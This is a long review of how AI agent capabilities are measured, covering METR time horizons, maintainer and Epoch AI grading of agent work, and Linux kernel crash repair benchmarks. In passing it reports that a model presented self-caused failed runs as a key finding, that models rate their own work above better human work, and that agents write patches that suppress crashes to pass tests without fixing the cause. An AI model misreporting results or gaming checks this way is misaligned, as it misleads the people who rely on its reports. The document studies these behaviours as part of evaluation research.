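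Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and seven weeks later considered that forecast much too low. The 12-hour estimate is imprecise because METR needs many failed tasks to locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, and Opus 4.6 failed few. One or two extra successes on the longest tasks can then move the estimate by many hours. The interval also overlaps heavily with that of Opus 4.5, which runs from about 3 to 12 hours.

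Small decisions in the analysis began to matter in the same range. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month later it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's ability, but could not find one. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, 2026) reports that the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but sometimes misread subtle instructions.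 Based on the tests, past trends and some information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on leading projects lasting several weeks.

METR released its next version on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the previous version, and some open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which models did worse than on coding. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a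 work week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold on the 2025 trend. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the two recent doubling times in Time Horizon 1.1. It therefore does not show that progress sped up during 2026. Faisal gives no interval for GPT-6 Astra. Assuming a 40-hour work week, the new horizon is more than three times the estimate for Opus 4.6 but still within that model's interval. The longer tasks make the new figure more credible than an extrapolation from the old task set would have been.

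### Errors in the hours and errors in the trend

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they compared a model that kept this assumption with flexible curves that let the effect of a doubling vary with task length. They fitted each version on some families of tasks and used it to predict results on the others. The flexible curves gave better average predictions on all 12 of their measures.

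The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer were hardly any harder for the models. A model whose horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours, although both gains are tenfold. The correction mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models in the data, all the curves nearly coincide.

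Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model, which does not require converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to order the models well and to track a real improvement in ability, even where the hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian worry more about the extension to longer tasks. Their data stop at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If 40-hour and 200-hour tasks are about equally hard for AIs, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the models. The November update moved into this range.

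The human times also contain errors. METR treats each one as exact, although it may be based on three or four people or on a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty throughout the calculation, using analysis code written mostly by AI. This made the confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%, because a person who gives up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

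The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, because it depends on the ratio between the horizons of older and newer models. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the ratio stays the same. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves the forecast date for agents reaching a given horizon by only about four months.

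An error that grows with task length would also change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the human times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. A large share of the times for the longest tasks are guesses, which could bias the trend in either direction.

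METR's two sets of results share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that appear in both. A stable past trend also leaves future progress uncertain. Moss fitted four reasonable models of progress to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, and they described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

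### Tasks cleaner than ordinary work

The most common objection to time horizons is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Each one is self-contained and comes with a definition of success and a way to check whether it has been met. Few of the tasks in an engineer's week are like this. Requests leave out details, and the relevant knowledge may be unwritten and known only to a colleague.

METR accepts much of this criticism. It made the tasks self-contained to be fair to agents and to people new to the project, and it describes them as much "cleaner" than most economically valuable work. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their scores dropped substantially when graders judged the whole result and not only what a program could check. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a professional's eight-hour day of work.

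METR defends the trend by arguing that if messy work is harder for agents by a constant factor, horizons on such work will be shorter but will grow at the same rate. It cites a study of nine benchmarks in fields including mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, where horizons differed widely but generally grew at rates similar to the seven-month doubling of the original chart. Even a tenfold gap between clean and messy tasks would then mean a delay of about two years at that rate, or one year at the current one.

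A critic writing on the AI news site Transformer rejects the support from other benchmarks because they share the same faults. Many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of them. Agreement between benchmarks with the same bias proves little. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, makes a similar point about METR's original tasks. Only 14 of them were of the lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time, and most of those were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which OpenAI has said are a focus of its training. One or two more successes among those 14 would have raised a model's horizon noticeably. The larger task set of January 2026 reduced the effect of single tasks, but not the overlap with what companies train for.

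The horizon also works less well in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relation between how long video-understanding tasks take people and how often AI succeeds at them, and they cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where a long task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a short one, the 50% point has little meaning.

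METR's defence therefore holds only if the gap between clean and messy work stays constant, which METR cannot establish from its software tasks. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, so companies may be improving their models faster on work that resembles METR's tasks than on other work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is growing. Naam cites horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work, which are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart.

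## Agent work graded by people

Automatic tests can check only what someone thought to test. Some researchers therefore use holistic grading, in which qualified people look at an agent's work and say whether they could use it as it stands. A change to a codebase has to work, but it may also need its own tests, documentation that meets the project's standards, the right formatting, and a design that fits the surrounding code.

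Suppose an agent fixes the truncated archives in the backup program by writing a new function for locking files, and every hidden test passes. The tests don't check for duplicate functions, but the maintainer would send the change back because the project already has a locking function, and the two versions will diverge once someone updates only one of them.

Graders can give a single verdict or score the work against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A verdict of "usable as it stands" comes close to the definition of autonomous completion. A rubric score shows roughly how much is missing, but work that nobody would accept can still score high.

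### METR's first comparison

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* measured the gap between code passing tests and being mergeable. METR took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, with 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The issues came from an earlier METR experiment on developer productivity, in which maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, and 1.3 hours on average. METR prepared a working environment for each issue and checked that the description required no private knowledge.

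An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple harness then attempted the issues without seeing the original developers' tests. It passed all of those tests in 38% of runs (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). METR staff read one submission for each of 15 tasks and judged that the project could not merge any of them without substantial extra work, although four had passed every test.

The table shows how common each type of defect was.

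| Defect | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts left untested | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the core function, changes that passed the tests had similar defects to those that failed, so the test results were little help in judging the rest of the work. Every change had at least three of the five types of defect. METR points out that each defect might be easy to fix, for instance by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation, but a change must have none of them to be mergeable.

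One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed a thorough set of 26 tests, and METR considered it functionally identical to the human one. But the agent ignored an existing function for counting characters and added redundant type checks, and its own tests, documentation and formatting fell short. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

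METR estimated that the 15 changes would take an average of 42 minutes each to repair. The four that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed for the average task. If these estimates are right, even an unmergeable draft would often save time. However, METR calls them very rough. Its staff compared each change with the finished human version, whereas a maintainer reviewing a new change has no finished version to compare it with and must first find the faults.

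The instructions may account for some of the defects. METR told the agent to test its solution and explain how a reviewer could repeat the tests, but did not state the projects' documentation requirements. It also told the agent to run any style checks in the repository, but 11 of the 15 changes still had formatting, style-check or type errors. Both projects are also old and large, with hundreds of contributors and stricter standards than much commercial or private code.

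Finding no mergeable changes in a sample of 15 doesn't rule out that the agent sometimes produces them. If 18% of its changes were mergeable, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time. The evidence on changes that pass the tests is even weaker, because there were only four. If half of such changes were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time.

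### Maintainers review changes that pass the tests

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with four active maintainers, who decide what enters real projects. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest, all of which are included in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The main analysis used only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

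The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested revisions. METR mixed the AI-written changes with 47 that human developers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones, or that their projects had already accepted them. The blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer could recognise an old change or guess from a change's style that an AI had written it.

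The reviewers accepted 68% of the human changes, although their own projects had already merged them. On average, they rated these changes 90% of the way to mergeable, so much of the disagreement seems to have been over final details.

METR used the 68% as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. With changes that failed the tests counted as rejections, the models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

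METR treats the 68% as exact in its adjustment, although it comes from only 47 changes. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81%, so an unadjusted acceptance rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. The evidence supports an adjusted score of "roughly half", but nothing more precise.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes varied by model and ranged from poor style to failure to fix the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work because many of its additional passing changes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. The test results barely reflected this improvement, since METR had 60 test-passing changes from Opus 4 to send for review and 63 from Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 had substantially more trouble with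 code quality than the Anthropic models.

The choice of grader also affects time horizons. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on these tasks at about 50 minutes with tests as the grader and about eight minutes with maintainers. Both figures are unstable because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length, but METR considers the large difference between them its most robust finding about horizons.

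METR's defence of its time-horizon trend depends on this gap staying constant as models improve. In the maintainer study, scores from human review rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean the gap is growing. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4 points with a standard error of 12. The data are compatible with the gap growing, staying constant or shrinking.

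Maintainers in this study were told to ignore missing tests, the most common defect among the changes METR reviewed in August 2025. That may help explain why so many more changes were acceptable this time, though every August change would still have had at least two defects with missing tests ignored. The tasks were also much smaller, so there was less to document and there were fewer chances for mistakes. The human changes averaged about 17 lines, compared with over 500 in the August study.

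The maintainers also had less help than usual, because the projects' automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger gap could reflect either higher standards at the project or a strict reviewer.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

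All the models in METR's two studies are more than a year old. For current models, the most direct evidence of this kind comes from Epoch AI, which tests them on tasks its staff regularly do, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a model has to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and graders apply the rubric they would use for an employee's work. The score is the percentage of rubric items that the work meets. At 100%, Epoch would be willing to automate the task.

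In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models in November, including the successors of both. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but on a data centre analysis task, two Claude models met the lower standard that Epoch expects of a contractor.

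Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have roughly equal scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results but differ by 17 points on real work, so choosing a model by its benchmark scores is risky. Fable's score rose by 17 points between the two reports, but it is hard to say from this how fast the models are improving, because a comparison over such a short time is sensitive to any change in the tasks or the grading.

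A model that averages 82% may not be able to do 82% of the work. If a task had ten rubric items and the model met each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all ten in only 14% of attempts. Real items are not independent, and some are much harder than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions, which may earn points, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. They write that Epoch would have rejected or returned every October submission if a person had handed it in.

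A person still had to check the results. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This would have misled anyone who read only the conclusion, and checking the final calculations would not have revealed the mistake because it was in the experimental setup. In a design task, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

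In November, Hong found related faults in models doing research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. When used unsupervised, a model that overrates its own work is less likely to improve it before submitting.

No model met the standard on any task, but that result depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will always seem unable to do the ones that remain. The tasks also cover much more than engineering, and models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, so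 the average probably understates how they would do on programming alone.

AI agents complete few freelance projects to the standard a paying client would expect, but the share is rising. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with the work of a paid professional, and a project counts as automated only if the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. When the benchmark was released, the best agent automated 2.5%. The newer models also had better harnesses, which may account for some of the increase. The projects include web applications and data analysis, but many involve architecture, video, audio or 3D design, so the rate for software work could be quite different.

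### Tasks that require judgment

Engineering teams have to make some decisions, such as which problem to work on or whether a measurement is worth taking, long before anyone can test whether they were right. METR found weakness in this kind of judgment when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In one open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

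The November 2026 capability update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind. Newsroom America, summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar task, based on conceptual arguments that people had rated, in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. A program can compare a model's scores with such ratings, but the standard is still human judgment.

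Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed test useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The article does not define the bar, but these statements can both be true if it stands for a competent design rather than one METR would actually use. Together they suggest that models have become noticeably better at designing tests, but not yet good enough to produce one that METR's staff would call useful.

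Progress on such hard-to-verify tasks is also difficult to track, and Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects it to remain so. METR can easily rerun an automatic test on every new model, but an expert has to read each new test design and judge whether it is good.

### Disagreement between graders

Qualified people can disagree about the same work, which is a problem for human grading but not for automatic tests. The maintainers who rejected nearly a third of the code already merged into their own projects are one example. Anthropic had the same problem when it built TASTE, a benchmark in which the task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Its designers looked for cases on which experienced researchers agree, but they still estimate that a researcher agrees with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

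A model that matched a typical researcher would therefore score about 77% on TASTE. With 92 comparisons, the margin of error at that level is about nine points either way. That is precise enough to tell an expert from someone guessing, but not a good model from a slightly better one. Choosing cases on which people agree makes the scores more reliable but leaves out contentious decisions, where good judgment may matter most.

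In one task from METR's August 2025 study, the reviewer thought it was unclear whether the agent's version or the human's was right. The task asked for a function that applies an operation to each element of an array. The agent's function then returned the array, while the human's returned nothing. The issue did not specify either behaviour, and the tests did not check for it. A strict maintainer could reject the agent's version over this difference, while another would not mind.

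Some standards are particular to one organisation, such as Epoch's chart style and stdlib-js's documentation rules. A new employee would also break such rules at first, then learn them from colleagues within a few weeks. METR thinks better prompts could resolve many of the code quality problems in its maintainer study. If so, a team could write its rules down once and reuse them for every task, which would take much less work than correcting each change. The standards may also shift as agents write and review more code.

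### The missing round of revision

Agents in METR's maintainer study had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, which is rarely how people work. OpenAI notes that issues and pull requests in open-source projects often came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The human-written changes in METR's sample were the versions that projects finally merged, often after such an exchange, while the AI-written changes were first drafts. METR therefore does not compare the agents directly with people or conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work.

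Feedback could make a large difference. In LongCLI-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate more than tripled when it received test results and tried again. A maintainer's comment, such as "use the existing locking function", is often more specific than test results, and an agent can probably act on it within minutes. A wrong overall approach is harder to fix through comments, because the reviewer may have to explain a different design.

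If a person corrects an agent's work, the agent hasn't completed the task on its own. Studies that give an agent only one attempt are therefore a fair test of autonomous completion, at least when the agent receives the project's rules in advance. But they underestimate what an agent and a reviewer can complete together.

Another AI could review the work instead, which would keep the process automatic, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. SWE-Cycle's AI grader nearly always agreed with human annotators, but Epoch's models preferred their own work to better human work. AI reviewers may be reliable at deciding whether code works but much less reliable at judging whether a design or an experiment is good.

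None of these studies measured how much reviewer time it takes to make an agent's first draft acceptable. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people each take to produce a finished change, including review and revision. An agent whose first drafts all fail could still save most of the work if a maintainer needs only ten minutes to review a draft and the agent fixes everything in one round. But if the maintainer has to explain the same problem four times, writing the change by hand may be faster.

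## Agents repairing Linux kernel crashes in benchmarks

Repairing Linux kernel crashes is one of the few engineering jobs in which software can both specify the task and check the result. A fuzzer, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of randomly varied inputs, triggers the crash, and another program writes the bug report. A benchmark can then test an agent's patch by rebuilding the kernel and repeating the input. In a test published in 2026, the best agent stopped 74% of the crashes, but its patches closely matched the developers' own fixes for only about 20% of the bugs. The share it actually repaired probably lies between those two figures.

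### One crash from start to finish

Syzkaller is a fuzzer that writes programs of up to ten system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel. Google's syzbot service runs it continuously on many versions of Linux. Syzbot also runs detectors for deadlocks, memory errors and other faults, and publishes a report whenever they find one (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *KGYM*).

One of these programs made the kernel follow an invalid pointer while reading the options for mounting a file system. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how kernel bugs get fixed, uses this crash as an example of a fault that lies far from its symptom. For such a crash, syzbot publishes a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time, and often a reproducer, the program that triggers the crash. Nobody describes what the code should have done.

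In the environment that Huang, Mathai and colleagues built for their benchmark, Live-kBench (*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, 2026), an agent given this crash would start in a container with the crash report, the reproducer and the right version of the kernel's source code, more than 20 million lines. The stack trace leads to the mount code, but the fault is in the security layer. Linux can run several security modules at once. The kernel calls each of them with the mount option, and a module returns one code if it has handled the option and another if it does not recognise it. The old code let a later "not recognised" override a module's earlier "handled", so the kernel went on to process an option that had already been handled. The developers fixed this by rewriting the function that combines the codes.

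An agent that reads only the functions in the stack trace would never see a faulty function outside it. Bai and colleagues found that 10.3% of the fixes in a set of 6,946 repaired syzbot bugs were outside the directory where the kernel crashed. Those bugs took a median of 55 days to fix, compared with 33 for the others.

After editing the code, the agent can run a command called `run_kernel`. A cluster of machines then applies the change, compiles the kernel, boots it in a virtual machine and runs the reproducer five times. The agent learns whether the code compiled and whether the kernel still crashes, and it gets a new stack trace if there is a crash. It can revise its patch and try again before submitting. For the final grade, the benchmark runs the reproducer 25 times, because many kernel crashes depend on timing and do not happen on every run.

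Huang and colleagues say that compiling and testing one kernel patch takes 30 minutes or more. They shortened this by storing partly compiled kernels, but testing a patch that compiled still took 20 minutes on average, split about evenly between building the kernel and running it. The agents tested their work 1.8 times per bug on average, which took 33 minutes, while the language model took less than five. People face the same delay. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, needed 18 boots to find a one-line fix with AI help, according to Prakash (2026), in *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug*.

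### Early results and the value of naming the faulty files

The first benchmark for repairing Linux kernel crashes was kBench, which runs on a testing platform called kGym. Its main set contains 279 crashes that developers fixed between 2018 and 2023. Mathai and colleagues tested models with a single prompt rather than as agents, giving each model the crash report and some source files and asking for a patch. When a search program chose the files, the best model stopped 0.72% of the crashes, or two of the 279. When the researchers supplied the files that the developers had changed, the best result was 5.38%, or 15 crashes.

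Naming the files is a substantial human contribution, because only someone who has already found the fault can do it. In this experiment, it raised the success rate more than sevenfold, but 95% of the crashes remained unfixed.

In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested kGym's method on 143 memory bugs and found that more than half of the patches could not be applied to the code, mostly because the models got details such as line numbers wrong. When they had GPT-4o rewrite whole functions and used a program to work out the changes, its success rate rose from 2.8% to 10.5%, with the same model and the same files named. The rest of the harness therefore also lowered the early scores.

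The early tests were also too lenient. kGym ran the reproducer in one virtual machine for ten minutes, while Shehada and colleagues ran it in 26 at once. In the 26-machine test, kGym's method stopped 1.4% of the crashes when told which files to edit, compared with the 5.38% kGym reported. Shehada and colleagues attribute the drop to intermittent crashes, which made up about a third of their set, but the two studies also used different bugs.

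Their own system used the stack trace and the earlier code change that had introduced the bug, instead of the file names. Developers had identified this change for each of the 143 bugs, so it was still a hint, though a weaker one than the file names. It raised GPT-4o's success rate from 17.5% to 21.7%. Existing tools can find the right change automatically about 75% of the time. With GPT-5 Thinking, the system reached 43.4% for $0.18 per bug.

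CrashFixer, also from 2025, works more like a developer. It forms several hypotheses about the cause of a crash, turns them into patches and refines these after each test. According to Shehada and colleagues, it stopped 65.6% of kBench crashes at $21.62 per bug, but it was told which files were faulty. LinuxFLBench, from the same year, tests only whether an agent can find the fault in the kernel's source code, the step that CrashFixer skips.

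kAgent, a later and stronger agent, reads execution logs, writes down a hypothesis about the cause of a crash, and tests and revises its patches. *kAgent* reports that the agent repaired up to 54.5% of kBench crashes without the file names and 65% with them, a difference of about ten percentage points. A crash counted as repaired if the reproducer no longer crashed the kernel.

On Live-kBench, telling one agent which files to fix lowered the share of crashes it stopped from 75.0% to 69.4%, but its patches matched the developers' fixes slightly more often (17.2% instead of 15.3%). Huang and colleagues think an agent directed to the right files is less likely to suppress the crash somewhere else. If so, the hint improved the patches even though it lowered the main score.

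### Results on Live-kBench

Live-kBench collects new bugs from syzbot every week, so it can test models on crashes that developers fixed after the models' training data ended. The first release has 534 bugs, reported between April 2024 and December 2025. The developers' fixes change 17 lines on average, about the same as in SWE-bench Verified, but the surrounding codebase is far larger.

The benchmark counts *plausible* patches, which stop the crash, and *equivalent* patches, which also have the same structure and logic as the developers' fix, apart from details such as variable names. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges nine times whether a patch is equivalent to the developers' fix, and the majority verdict counts.

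According to the paper's summary, three agents resolved 74% of crashes at the first attempt, and about 20% of patches closely matched the developers'. Both figures come from a single run of one agent, mini-SWE-agent, with Claude Opus 4.5. The other two agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, ran only with Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of agent made little difference with that model and no spending limit, as all three stopped 72–75% of crashes and 15–16% of their patches were equivalent to the developers'.

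The choice of model mattered more. The table shows mini-SWE-agent with a limit of $5.60 per bug.

| Model | Plausible patches | Equivalent patches | Equivalent share of plausible patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.6% | 8.2% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.2% | 14.7% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2% | 19.9% | 27% |

The last column shows that a larger share of stronger models' plausible patches match the real fix, which suggests that their advantage goes beyond suppressing more crashes. For Opus 4.5, the percentages correspond to 396 plausible patches, of which 106 were equivalent to the real fix. "First attempt" means one complete run, in which the agent could test and revise its patch several times.

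Huang and colleagues also report a 29% relative gain from execution feedback and a 25% relative advantage on older bugs. Both differences are smaller in percentage points. All the figures below are for mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Comparison | Measure | Lower rate | Higher rate | Points | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without and with feedback | Plausible | 58.1% | 75.0% | 16.9 | 29% |
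| Without and with feedback | Equivalent | 15.0% | 15.3% | 0.3 | 2% |
| Bugs fixed after and before the cutoff, average run | Plausible | 72.9% | 77.8% | 5.0 | 7% |
| Bugs fixed after and before the cutoff, average run | Equivalent | 13.6% | 16.7% | 3.1 | 23% |
| Bugs fixed after and before the cutoff, best of ten runs | Equivalent | 26.3% | 33.0% | 6.8 | 26% |

With feedback, the agent stopped many more crashes, but almost none of the net gain came from patches equivalent to the developers' fix. Without feedback, about a quarter of the patches that stopped the crash were equivalent to that fix. The feedback shows only whether the kernel crashed, so any patch that avoids the crash passes. Huang and colleagues conclude that part of the gain comes from patches that suppress the crash without repairing its cause. Some of the extra patches may be correct repairs that differ from the developers'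 fix.

With ten runs per bug, Gemini 3 Pro found an equivalent patch for 72 of the 218 bugs fixed before the training cutoff (33%) and 83 of the 316 fixed after it (26%). The rate is about 25% higher for older bugs, as one would expect if the model had seen some of the fixes in training, but the difference is uncertain. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the 6.8-point gap runs from −1 to 15 points, which includes zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did slightly better on older bugs, with 13.3% equivalent patches compared with 11.3% on newer ones. Memory may help a little, but Gemini 3 Pro still stopped 73% of the crashes whose fixes it could not have seen.

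Over ten runs, Gemini 3 Pro stopped the crash at least once for 482 of the 534 bugs, or 90%. It produced an equivalent patch at least once for 155, or 29%. A machine can identify the patches that stop the crash, but a person would have to look for the correct ones.

### Stopping a crash and repairing its cause

An agent could stop the mount crash by adding a check where the kernel failed. If the option's pointer is invalid, the new code skips the option and returns. The reproducer then runs to the end, and the patch counts as plausible. However, the security layer still gives a return code that wrongly indicates no module has handled the option. Another file system that receives this return code might reject a valid mount, and the reproducer would not reveal the problem because it never mounts that file system. The developers' repair corrects the return code in the security layer, so every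 file system receives the right one.

Huang and colleagues found three common patterns among plausible patches that did not match the real fix. Some return early and skip the faulty operation. Others replace a bad value with a valid one when they should have reported an error. Still others address the crash itself but leave related data or error handling inconsistent.

An early return can also be the correct repair. Bai and colleagues describe a crash in the code for low-power wireless networks, where the kernel tried to read security settings from an interface that only monitors traffic and has no such settings initialised. The developers added a few lines that skip the operation for monitoring interfaces, and maintainers carried the fix into seven older versions of Linux. An agent cannot tell from the crash alone whether skipping is right, because that depends on whether the operation should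 have happened at all.

Suppression is particularly tempting when a crash report describes a warning, a hang or some other symptom that looks harmless, as about a quarter of the reports in the survey do. In another case from the survey, syzbot reported only a warning in the kernel's networking code. The fault was a bounds check that compared an address with the wrong block of memory, so the kernel could return a wrong offset to a program. A patch that only removed the warning would have passed the reproducer test but left this fault in place.

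### How many patches are correct

Huang and colleagues argue that the share of correct patches must lie between the two rates, because an equivalent patch is correct and a patch that does not stop the crash is not. This leaves 290 of Claude Opus 4.5's patches, more than half of the benchmark, that stop the crash and may or may not be correct.

The lower figure understates the agent's success because a bug can have several good fixes. In the mount example, the developers' version calls every security module and records whether any of them handled the option. A version that stopped at the first module to handle it would probably also be sound, but the judge would not count it because the logic differs. The judge's mistakes affect the figure less. When the researchers compared its verdicts with people's on 79 patches, it classified 23 as equivalent and the people classified 25, although they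 disagreed about eight individual patches.

The developers' fixes are also an imperfect standard. At least 2.1% of the fixes studied by Bai and colleagues later needed repair. In one network protocol, a fix kept an object in memory while a socket was closing, but some sockets have no such object, so the code needed a second fix. An agent that reproduced the first fix exactly would have received full credit for a faulty patch.

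The upper figure of 74% has errors in both directions. A crash that happens in one run out of 20 has a 28% chance of not appearing in 25 test runs, so some plausible patches have not stopped the crash. The researchers estimate that using 50 runs would lower the rate by at most two or three percentage points. Some rejected patches fixed the reported bug, but the reproducer then hit a different, older bug and crashed the kernel again. The benchmark counts these patches as failures, so the true rate could be above 74%.

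People who reviewed patches that stopped the crash found that most were not adequate repairs. Shehada and colleagues checked 31 such patches written by GPT-4o and judged 10 probably correct and 14 wrong. The other seven changed the right functions but didn't deal properly with the cause. They report similar results for CrashFixer, with 33% of patches probably correct and 52% wrong. If a third of Opus 4.5's plausible patches were correct, it would have repaired about 25% of the bugs in Live-kBench.

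That estimate is probably too low, because the newer model's patches matched the developers' more often and the reviewers judged correctness partly by similarity to the developers' patch. Even so, the true rate would have to be far higher than these results to approach 74%. The measure researchers most often report for kernel repair is therefore weak evidence that agents can complete repairs on their own, although it does show that they can produce a patch worth reading for most reproducible crashes.

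The seven patches in the middle group could still help a developer because they pointed to the right functions, but none of these studies measured how much time that saves.

### Harder crashes and newer models

In September 2026, Bai and colleagues tested newer agents on a deliberately difficult set of 80 crashes for which the developers had revised their own first fix. Two AI judges decided whether each agent's patch removed the same cause as the developers' final fix, and the researchers settled disagreements. An agent running Claude Fable 5 fixed three crashes and partly fixed another 19. A Codex 5.6 agent fixed four and partly fixed 17. CrashFixer fixed the most, five.

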